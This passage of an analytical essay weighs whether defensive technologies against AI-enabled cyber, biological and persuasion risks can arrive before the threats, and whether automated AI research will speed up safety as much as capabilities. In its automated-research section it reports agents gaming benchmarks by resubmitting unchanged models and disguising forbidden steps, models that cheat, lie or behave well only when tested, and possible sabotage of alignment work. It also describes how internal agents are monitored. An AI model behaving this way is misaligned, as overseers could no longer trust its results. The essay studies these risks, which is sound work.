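The estimate could be wrong in either direction. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, performed significantly below the most recent closed models. Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The head start could also end early if someone stole a restricted model, or if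 a rival company released a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

Attackers with little money may have to wait longer, because the first open model to reach a given level may need expensive hardware. That delay is shrinking too. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach one level of benchmark performance had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri warns that developers may have tuned some small models to do well on benchmarks, so their practical abilities may have improved less than their scores suggest.

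Defenders keep some advantage after the first head start ends. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, then by the time open models match today's closed models, the newest closed models will handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Defenders who always have the newest model should therefore find flaws that attackers with open models miss. In the example with 100 flaws, an attacker who finds 50 will have five zero-days if the defender finds 90, compared with 25 if the defender also finds 50. This advantage depends on defenders repairing the flaws they find.

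Some critics suspect that companies exaggerate the danger of a model to make it seem impressive. GPT-5.5 soon performed about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's tests, which made Anthropic's caution look less necessary. Developments Today notes that this doesn't mean the risks are unreal. But restricting one model achieves little if people can use another with similar abilities. Differential access probably works best when the leading companies apply similar limits.

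A more serious criticism is that access goes to the organisations that need it least. Large technology firms have the staff to use a restricted model, while a small water company may not know that it exists. Supporters can reply that a few firms make software that almost everyone uses, so a repair to a popular browser can protect hundreds of millions of people. This is a strong argument for starting with those firms, but doing so does not help organisations that run their own programs. Restricting access also lets AI companies decide who counts as a defender, which is the kind of central control that Buterin wants defensive technology to avoid.

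Restrictions can also hurt legitimate defenders. Bengio and colleagues warn that blocking most cyber requests can slow the spread of protective tools, while attackers can switch to open models. Programmes like Daybreak partly address this by letting approved users work with fewer refusals. But the incidents in which AI agents attacked targets outside their tests suggest that an approved user may still lose control of the model.

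### Why biology is different

Biological defence depends on laboratories, factories and people in a way that software defence does not. A software company can send the same fix to a million computers at almost no cost, but a vaccine maker has to produce every dose, and health workers have to deliver it.

Defenders also can't list every possible pathogen and prepare for each in advance, so it is harder for them to reach the point where further investment favours defence. Better AI doesn't guarantee protection either. In an example from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), someone uses a fairly weak model to develop a toxic agent, and even a much more capable model might not easily find a cure. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that biology already favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage.

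Attackers also have physical work to do, which so far seems to have limited how much AI helps beginners. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt tasks modelled on the steps needed to recreate a virus. Some could use AI, and the rest could use only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

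These percentages represent four of 77 people and five of 76, so the trial could have missed a real effect. A rough 95% interval includes an increase of about six percentage points from AI, which would almost double the completion rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025 and did not test people who already had training.

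AISI's results are more worrying. With AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The difference may be partly because AI helps more with planning than with handling cells and equipment. But AISI's internal studies found that beginners could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, so the evidence on practical work is mixed.

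In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help with biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

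These findings do not contradict Hong and colleagues' result, because trained attackers may benefit from AI long before beginners do. But the findings are weaker evidence than an independent trial, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them.

Much of the relevant software is outside these companies' control. Specialised AI tools can design proteins and even whole viruses that infect bacteria. One survey cited by Bengio and colleagues found safeguards on only 3% of 375 biological tools. Another found that 23% of the highest-performing tools had a high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source.

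DNA screening is the biological defence most like a software update, because the screening software can be updated quickly. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is before producing anything. AI may help them recognise designs that don't closely resemble a known threat. But an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen. The safety report describes screening as one possible safeguard, and the Singapore participants want it to be global.

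Surveillance can give health agencies more time to respond if screening fails. For example, when infections double every week, detecting an outbreak three weeks sooner lets agencies respond when there are one eighth as many cases. AI can help them notice an unusual pattern of illness, but they still have to collect samples, confirm the cause and trace contacts.

AI can speed up the design of a vaccine or drug, but design is often a small part of the development time. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but US regulators didn't authorise it until December, after trials that took most of the year. An instant design would have saved only a few days. AI could help more with new drugs, because researchers have to search through many candidates to find them, but AI-designed proteins often fail, so they still need laboratory tests.

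People can avoid this delay by preparing defences before an attack. Governments can stockpile protective equipment, building owners can filter indoor air, and researchers can develop antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Spending on such preparation is still small. The UK's AISI has awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting society from AI-related risks, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024.

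### Which steps does AI speed up?

| Step | Computer security | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the threat | Much faster for both sides | Faster analysis, but samples still take time to collect |
| Designing a defence | Often minutes or hours | Faster, but many designs fail |
| Testing it | Partly automated; slow for critical systems | Slow, because of laboratory work and clinical trials |
| Producing copies | Almost instant without AI | Slow, because of factories and materials |
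| Reaching the people at risk | Slow, especially for old or custom-built systems | Slow, because of transport, staff and public willingness |
| Carrying out an attack | Increasingly automated | Still requires equipment, materials and practical skill |

AI speeds up every stage of an attack in computer security, but it speeds up defence only until a fix has to be installed. Defenders could remove much of the installation delay without new science, through automatic updates and paid help for organisations that can't maintain their own systems. In biology, physical work slows both sides, which currently gives defenders some protection against beginners.

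That protection could weaken if machines take over more laboratory work. AI agents can already operate some laboratory equipment, and an attacker who could hand the practical steps over to them would need much less skill. Automated laboratories would also help vaccine developers, but trials and production would still take months.

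## Can AI tools for forecasting, fact-checking and negotiation arrive in time to help?

In both computer security and biology, protection is often delayed until someone agrees to pay for patches, stockpiles or air filters. The main argument for prioritising tools that improve judgement and agreement is that they could speed up such decisions whatever the danger is. Suppose a society faces five separate risks of 2% each. A tool that made each a tenth less likely would lower the total risk by about one percentage point, as much as a specialised defence that halved one of them.

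Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect forecasts and fact-checks to keep people from misreading events, and negotiation tools to help rivals stop racing. If rivals all trusted a forecaster with a good record, they might also agree on what to expect. Fact-checking systems could assess how truthful other AI systems are, and negotiation tools could help rivals find terms and commit to them. Forethought calls such capabilities "artificial wisdom". These tools help only if people act on the results.

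### Forecasting

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three sub-agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it answered 7%. Its reasoning was that scientists would need to overcome more than 200 viruses, finish trials in time, and persuade people to take precautions against a mild illness. Four independent conditions with a 50% chance each would all be met only about 6% of the time.

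Other systems combine several models. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from a group of models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Developers can also give a system only the information available at some past date, compare its forecast with what happened, and try again with different instructions. People can't practise this way because they remember the outcome.

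In spring 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of leading AI systems on 99 questions. For a yes-or-no question, the AI team's score is

100 × ln(p_AI / p_professionals)

where each p is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. The AI team averaged −1.25, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. If the professionals gave 80% to an event that happened, a score of −20 means that the AI team gave it about 65%, and −1.25 means about 79%. The 95% interval for the 2026 average runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the teams may have been equally good. As individuals, however, nine of the ten professionals outscored every AI system.

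On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the hundreds of entrants answered questions on subjects such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winning system belonged to Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. But the cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

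Superforecasters are the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench includes questions that a program generates from published data and questions from prediction platforms, which more often involve one-off events. On the platform questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

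Critics have two good reasons for doubt. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistics to compare them with newer AI forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute itself accepts that the comparison grows less reliable over time and plans to ask superforecasters again this autumn. Dominus (2026) adds that entrants receive the current market price with each market question. After correcting for the number of forecasters tested, none of the 527 had beaten that price and 442 had done worse, so a program that copied the price would have outscored most of them. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it, but their similar scores may partly reflect the price they both saw.

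Together, these results suggest that the best AI systems forecast about as well as expert forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. They are also far cheaper and faster. A forecast from a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes about ten minutes.

### From predicting events to choosing policies

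A government deciding whether to pause AI training needs conditional forecasts of what would happen if it did and if it didn't, and these are harder to make. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them. The experts there think AI has since improved but is still behind the best superforecasters.

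Even an accurate conditional forecast can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose 20 of 100 possible futures contain warning signs of an AI accident. The government pauses training in 15 of those 20 and in 5 of the other 80. A pause halves the chance of an accident, from 40% to 20% where there are warning signs and from 2% to 1% where there are none. The overall chance of an accident is then about 15% in futures with a pause and 4% in those without. The pause looks harmful because the government mostly uses it when the risk is already high.

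A forecaster can correct for this by comparing futures that differ only in the policy. Ten relevant yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to consider but manageable for an AI system. To test whether AI can do this well, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and observe the result.

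AI progress is particularly hard to forecast, and both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. Astral Codex Ten recounts that earlier this summer, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved math problems, this year. Forecasters usually start from how often something happened in the past and adjust slightly, which may work badly in a field that changes this quickly. Some experts instead see these misses as one large error, since all AI capabilities tend to advance together. Either way, a system's good record on elections and oil prices is weak evidence that it can warn governments about the next dangerous AI capability.

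### Fact-checking and mediation

Some social networks let users attach corrective notes to misleading posts, and publish a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In *Supernotes* (2024), De and colleagues used a language model to combine users' draft notes into new versions. A second model, trained on past ratings, chose the version most likely to win broad approval. Participants preferred it to the best existing note about three quarters of the time. This is encouraging because slow or badly worded notes help few readers. However, people can prefer a note without changing their minds, and the model relied on facts users had already found.

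Conversations with AI may change beliefs more directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which dialogues with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and a 2026 study by Costello and others in which language models persuaded people to adopt such beliefs.

The best-known experiment on mediation is a 2024 study in *Science* by Google DeepMind researchers, who tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted statements that the group might endorse, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the most support. Members then criticised the statement and the system revised it. Across experiments with more than 5,700 participants, people preferred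 the system's statements to those of human mediators, and group members' views often moved closer together.

Unlike those participants, negotiators often have reason to hide their views. Suppose one AI company would accept a pause of up to four months and its rival wants at least three. A deal is possible, but if the first claims it can accept only two months and the second demands six, they may give up. A mediator that both trusted could ask each for its real limit in private and reveal only whether the limits overlap. Each company might still exaggerate to the mediator in the hope of better terms. AI mediation could also help rivals find a deal before it could help them keep it, and neither company would sign without a way to check that the other had paused.

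### Persuasion has advanced too

AI systems already persuade people better than human experts do, at least in text. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

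The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000, except among ordinary members of the public, where the top tenth each received £10. Elite debaters, including four world champions, also chose the proposals and were paid for eight hours of preparation. Some later returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

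| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (percentage points) | AI's lead over them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who talked with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more.

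The AI's main advantage seems to be the amount of information it can provide. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also reduced its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all 13 groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the effect of the limit.

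A system that is good at explaining can also be good at misleading. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were hardly more likely to suspect their conversation partner of making things up when more of its claims were false (the correlation was 0.05). At ten minutes per claim, a person would need more than six hours to check 37 claims, while software could do it much faster. The study used an automated system to extract claims and check them against web searches, but participants had no such help during the conversation. A fact-checker inside a messaging program could provide some of that help, although users would have to trust it and notice its warnings.

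Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on new donations after about four and a half months. Outside a paid study, few people might spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger, and people may trust a friend or doctor more than any chatbot. But an AI can hold many conversations at once and talk to the same person repeatedly, and nobody yet knows whether repetition makes the effects last.

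### Who would use these tools?

Politicians are hard to convince even with accurate forecasts. One explanation, from Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), is that decision-makers can't learn from a single probability why something is likely, what would change it or how the alternatives compare. Its author, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, thinks AI can help because it can answer follow-up questions in detail. That is plausible, but the persuasion experiments are a reason for caution. An official who can't check 37 claims about a policy may accept a wrong forecast because its explanation is impressive. A public record of a system's past forecasts is a better basis for trust, since a persuasive explanation can't improve that record.

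The tools may also serve whoever can pay for them. A co-founder of Preseen says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers, and he worries that Russia or China may have better systems. Both sides can benefit when a rival has a tool that finds good treaties, but they may not when the rival can predict its opponent's next move. Persuasive AI could give influence to the companies that build the models even if everyone had equal access, because those companies can decide which positions a model will argue for.

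Cost is less of an obstacle in forecasting. Hobbyists made seven of the ten best systems in Metaculus's spring tournament, so a small charity or a poor country could probably afford a good forecaster. Either might have more trouble getting the private data that some startups give their systems, or finding staff with time to use the results.

### Would the tools arrive anyway?

Specialised work on AI forecasting seems to help. Metaculus runs simple systems that give different models the same basic instructions. At least one of them reached the top ten in several earlier forecasting tournaments, but none did in spring 2026. Special effort may still seem wasteful if general progress in AI will soon produce the same tools. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasters.

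Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that even a small speed-up can matter if it changes which of two capabilities comes first. Suppose AI will be able to automate AI research in 12 months, and general models will be able to give governments reliable advice about it in 15. A specialised adviser developed six months sooner than the general models would be ready in month 9, three months before AI could automate AI research. If the general models would need 24 months, the same lead would bring the advice forward to month 18, which is still too late to come first.

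The calculation must also include the time people take to adopt the tool. If officials needed a year to test the adviser and learn to rely on it, they would not be using it until month 21. They could do much of that work in advance by starting with a less capable version.

It is largely too late to put protections in place before AI can persuade people, so faster work on fact-checking can only shorten the time people are exposed. Tools that advise governments on automated AI research could still arrive before that research does, but governments would need forecasts of AI progress and the effects of policy, and AI systems have not yet shown they can make these forecasts well.

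## Will automated research speed up safety as much as capabilities?

Using AI systems to do AI research and development (AI R&D automation) could change the relative progress of safety and capabilities more than any grant programme. A programme that doubles the number of safety researchers can at best roughly double their output. If AI systems did most research, one field might advance five times as fast as before and another only twice as fast, depending on which kinds of research AI does well. How computing power is divided between the fields would also matter more, because the AI researchers would run on it.

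Companies could run as many automated researchers as their computing power allowed, day and night. Chan and colleagues think some speed-up is plausible, even though a shortage of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could limit it.

### Why capabilities might gain more

AI agents do best at work that can be scored quickly and reliably. An agent trying to improve a model's mathematics can train a new version, test it on problems with known answers, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat the process hundreds of times. There is no answer key for whether a model would deceive its users, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested.

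Automated safety research could also be wrong without anyone noticing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. The agents might sabotage the work or visibly fail to find a solution, but even honest agents could produce convincing research with critical errors that neither they nor people detect. Much alignment research consists of loosely defined tasks that people find hard to supervise, so developers might wrongly conclude that the next model was safe. People usually notice errors in capability research sooner, because the new model doesn't improve.

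Agents might also fake results. In his Hinton Lectures of November 2026, Paul Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He expects much faster capability gains within a year or two, and thinks no proposed fix for cheating is reliable yet. An agent could cheat in capability research too, but customers would probably notice if a supposedly better model was no better. A false safety result might go unnoticed until the model did serious harm.

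If people have to check more of the work in safety research, they will limit its speed. Human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If AI does a share p of the work k times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, then

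speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/k]

Suppose AI works ten times as fast as people. If it can do 89% of capability research, that research becomes five times as fast. If it can do only 56% of safety research, safety research becomes only twice as fast. Even with infinitely fast AI, safety research would be only about 2.3 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 44%.

### Why safety might gain as much

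Much safety research is ordinary engineering, such as building tests, writing monitoring software and running the same experiment on many models. AI agents that speed up capability research can speed up this work too. Few people work on safety, so cheap automated labour may help the field more than it would help a larger one.

Automation could also make research easier to oversee. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave detailed records of their work, and that companies can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. If AI writes the code and runs the experiments, people have more time to check the work. However, companies might use that time to advance capabilities instead, or employ fewer researchers. Those who remain might gradually lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

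Agents can already help check published work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI system receives the code and data behind a paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. Such agents could check safety results that nobody now has time to repeat, although repeating an experiment doesn't show that it measured the right thing.

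Some parts of capability research are also hard to score. A company can afford only a few training runs at its largest scale, so researchers have to judge which ideas from small experiments will still work at that scale. The two fields therefore differ in degree, and nobody has measured by how much.

### Agents that fix known safety failures

The best evidence that AI can speed up safety research comes from an experiment with a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated alignment researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to work on, including deception, sycophancy, leaking private information and obeying jailbreaks.

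Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent studied earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before it saw any results. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed:

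share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark. A model that closed half of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0%, while an ordinary average would give 33%. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

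The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for plans in which AI helps align its successors, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten failures.

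Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, to propose methods for the same benchmarks. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents tested and revised their ideas many times and the human researchers couldn't. The agents' score was the best of about 150, so it probably includes some luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would on average be about 8 points too high. The human ideas were also easy to beat on three of the failures, because none scored above zero there without harming the model's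 other abilities. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

The result is stronger evidence about cost and scale than about who has better ideas. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, which suggests that agents may need little human direction once someone has built good benchmarks.

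Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step. None of the methods the researchers reported as best came from these attempts. They caution that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

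The same approach may not work for the most serious problems. Some failures have no benchmark because they are rare or have not appeared yet. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If a test takes two days, researchers can run it once in the time they could run a half-hour test 96 times. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

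### Agents that attempt open-ended research

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

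The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas similar to the authors' own, then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same problems during the work, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

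Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the two experiments together suggest that an agent can be good at finding a solution when someone else has defined success, but poor at deciding what counts as success. Neither experiment compared safety with capabilities. Poor judgment about what counts as success would slow safety research more than capabilities research if a larger share of the important problems in safety lack a reliable score, which seems likely but is not certain.

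### What do figures from inside Anthropic show?

Anthropic has begun to publish figures on its own research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of that research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did not reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

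Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development, but this figure combines safety and capability research, so it doesn't show which of them Anthropic is automating faster. Anthropic also rates its own work, using records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

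In one week in July, safety research received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, but about 12% of the computing power used for research that AI carried out. The share of computing power that went to AI-run research was therefore about twice as high for safety as for capabilities. This may mean that agents are at least as useful to Anthropic's safety researchers as to its capabilities researchers. It may also only mean that people still direct the largest capabilities experiments, which use a great deal of computing power.

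Both percentages probably understate safety's share. Soni explains in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capabilities equally. Some safety research also needs many hours of human work and little computing power. But the figures come from one week at one company, so they cannot show a trend.

Capabilities already seem to be speeding up. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The Indian Express reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration (*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considers that figure very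 uncertain.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't necessarily make the whole company faster. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions. A survey that found safety researchers gaining less than their colleagues would have the same weaknesses.

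METR's estimate covers only capabilities, so it doesn't show whether safety research is speeding up as much. Some evidence suggests that human checking could become a bottleneck. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that one monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. If the number of flagged records doubled and people still read 50, they would see one in 4,000 instead of one in 2,000.

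### How much computing power would safety need?

Suppose automation makes capability research five times as fast and safety research twice as fast. Before automation, a dangerous capability was six years away and its safeguard four, so the safeguard would have arrived two years early. After automation, the capability arrives in 1.2 years and the safeguard in two, so people are unprotected for almost ten months even though safety research has sped up.

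A company could try to correct this by giving safety more computing power. The amount depends on the returns to computing power. Assume that progress in each field is proportional to its share of computing power raised to the power γ. If γ is 1, doubling the share doubles progress. If γ is 0.5, doubling the share raises progress by only 41%. With s₀ as safety's share before automation, safety keeps its old speed relative to capabilities if its new share s satisfies

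s / (1 − s) = (5/2)^(1/γ) × s₀ / (1 − s₀)

| Safety's share before automation | Share needed if γ = 1 | Share needed if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 13.8% | 28.5% |
| 12% | 25.4% | 46.0% |

If safety's share starts at 6% and γ is 1, the company would have to more than double that share. Both fields would then advance about 4.6 times as fast as before automation, and the safeguard would again arrive first, by about five months. Capability research would lose only 8% of its speed, because safety's share started so small.

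The weak point is the assumption that safety research can always use more computing power. If safety research is only twice as fast because people have to do 44% of the work, as in the earlier example, extra computing power can't make it more than about 2.3 times as fast. To go beyond that, the company would also need more people to check results, or better methods for letting AI check them.

### Which measurements would settle the question?

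*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to predict how automated AI research will develop. Most of the information is what companies choose to release. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how far they have automated safety research compared with capability research, and a few of their metrics would be especially informative on this question.

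The most direct test would be to give the same AI agents safety and capability projects that take people equally long. The test should include open-ended projects like those Kirgis and colleagues used, and reviewers should not know whether a person or an AI did the work. To reliably distinguish a success rate of 40% in one field from 20% in the other, researchers would need about 80 projects in each field. At $3,000 a project, running the models alone would cost $480,000. An AI company could easily afford that, but finding enough unpublished papers and expert reviewers would be harder.

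Companies could also run randomised trials in which safety and capability teams do some tasks with AI and some without it. These would show how much AI helps each team, with fewer of the problems of staff surveys. Companies would also need to measure errors, since a safety team that produces twice as many results gains little if many of them are wrong. They could plant known mistakes in automated research and count how many the reviewers find. They could also recheck a random sample of old results each year to see how many errors the first review missed.

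Records of how companies use computing power would show whether safety research gets enough of it to make up for being automated more slowly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job that runs on their chips and classify it by purpose. Dean and Larsen argue that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the computing power a company uses, the error could be as large as the entire safety share that Anthropic reported. To measure safety's share reliably, auditors would therefore need more precise records, or the share would have to be much larger.

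The value of γ is also unknown. A company could estimate it by giving similar safety projects different amounts of computing power and comparing how many sound results each produces. If doubling the computing power produced almost no additional sound results, the company would know that a shortage of people or ideas was limiting safety research, and that a larger share of the chips would not solve the problem.

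## Can the order of arrival be changed on purpose?

Every proposal to develop protective technology sooner assumes that people can influence when a technology arrives. Technological determinists doubt this because they think physical constraints and economic incentives largely determine what people invent and when. If they are right, a government or charity that tries to change the order will achieve little.

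### Does determinism rule out changing the order?

Three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, make the determinist case for AI in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses now. They compare civilisation to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

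Their main evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain that April. *Progression of the Inevitable* adds five inventors of the electric telegraph and four of photography. Language models seem to fit the pattern too. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

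These cases suggest that one person who refuses to work on a dangerous technology may hardly delay it. Without von Ohain, a working jet engine would have arrived about a month later. But historians use "simultaneous" loosely. *Progression of the Inevitable* counts logarithms as a simultaneous invention, although one of their three inventors was three years ahead of the others. A delay that long could matter for AI, because if the time horizon of AI agents doubles every four months, it grows about 500-fold in three years.

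Bostrom's completion conjecture is a weaker claim, because it concerns which capabilities people will eventually have, while the exposure window depends on when they get them. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) accepts that research funding can bring some capabilities forward, but argues that neglected ones still arrive because better instruments and knowledge eventually make them so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

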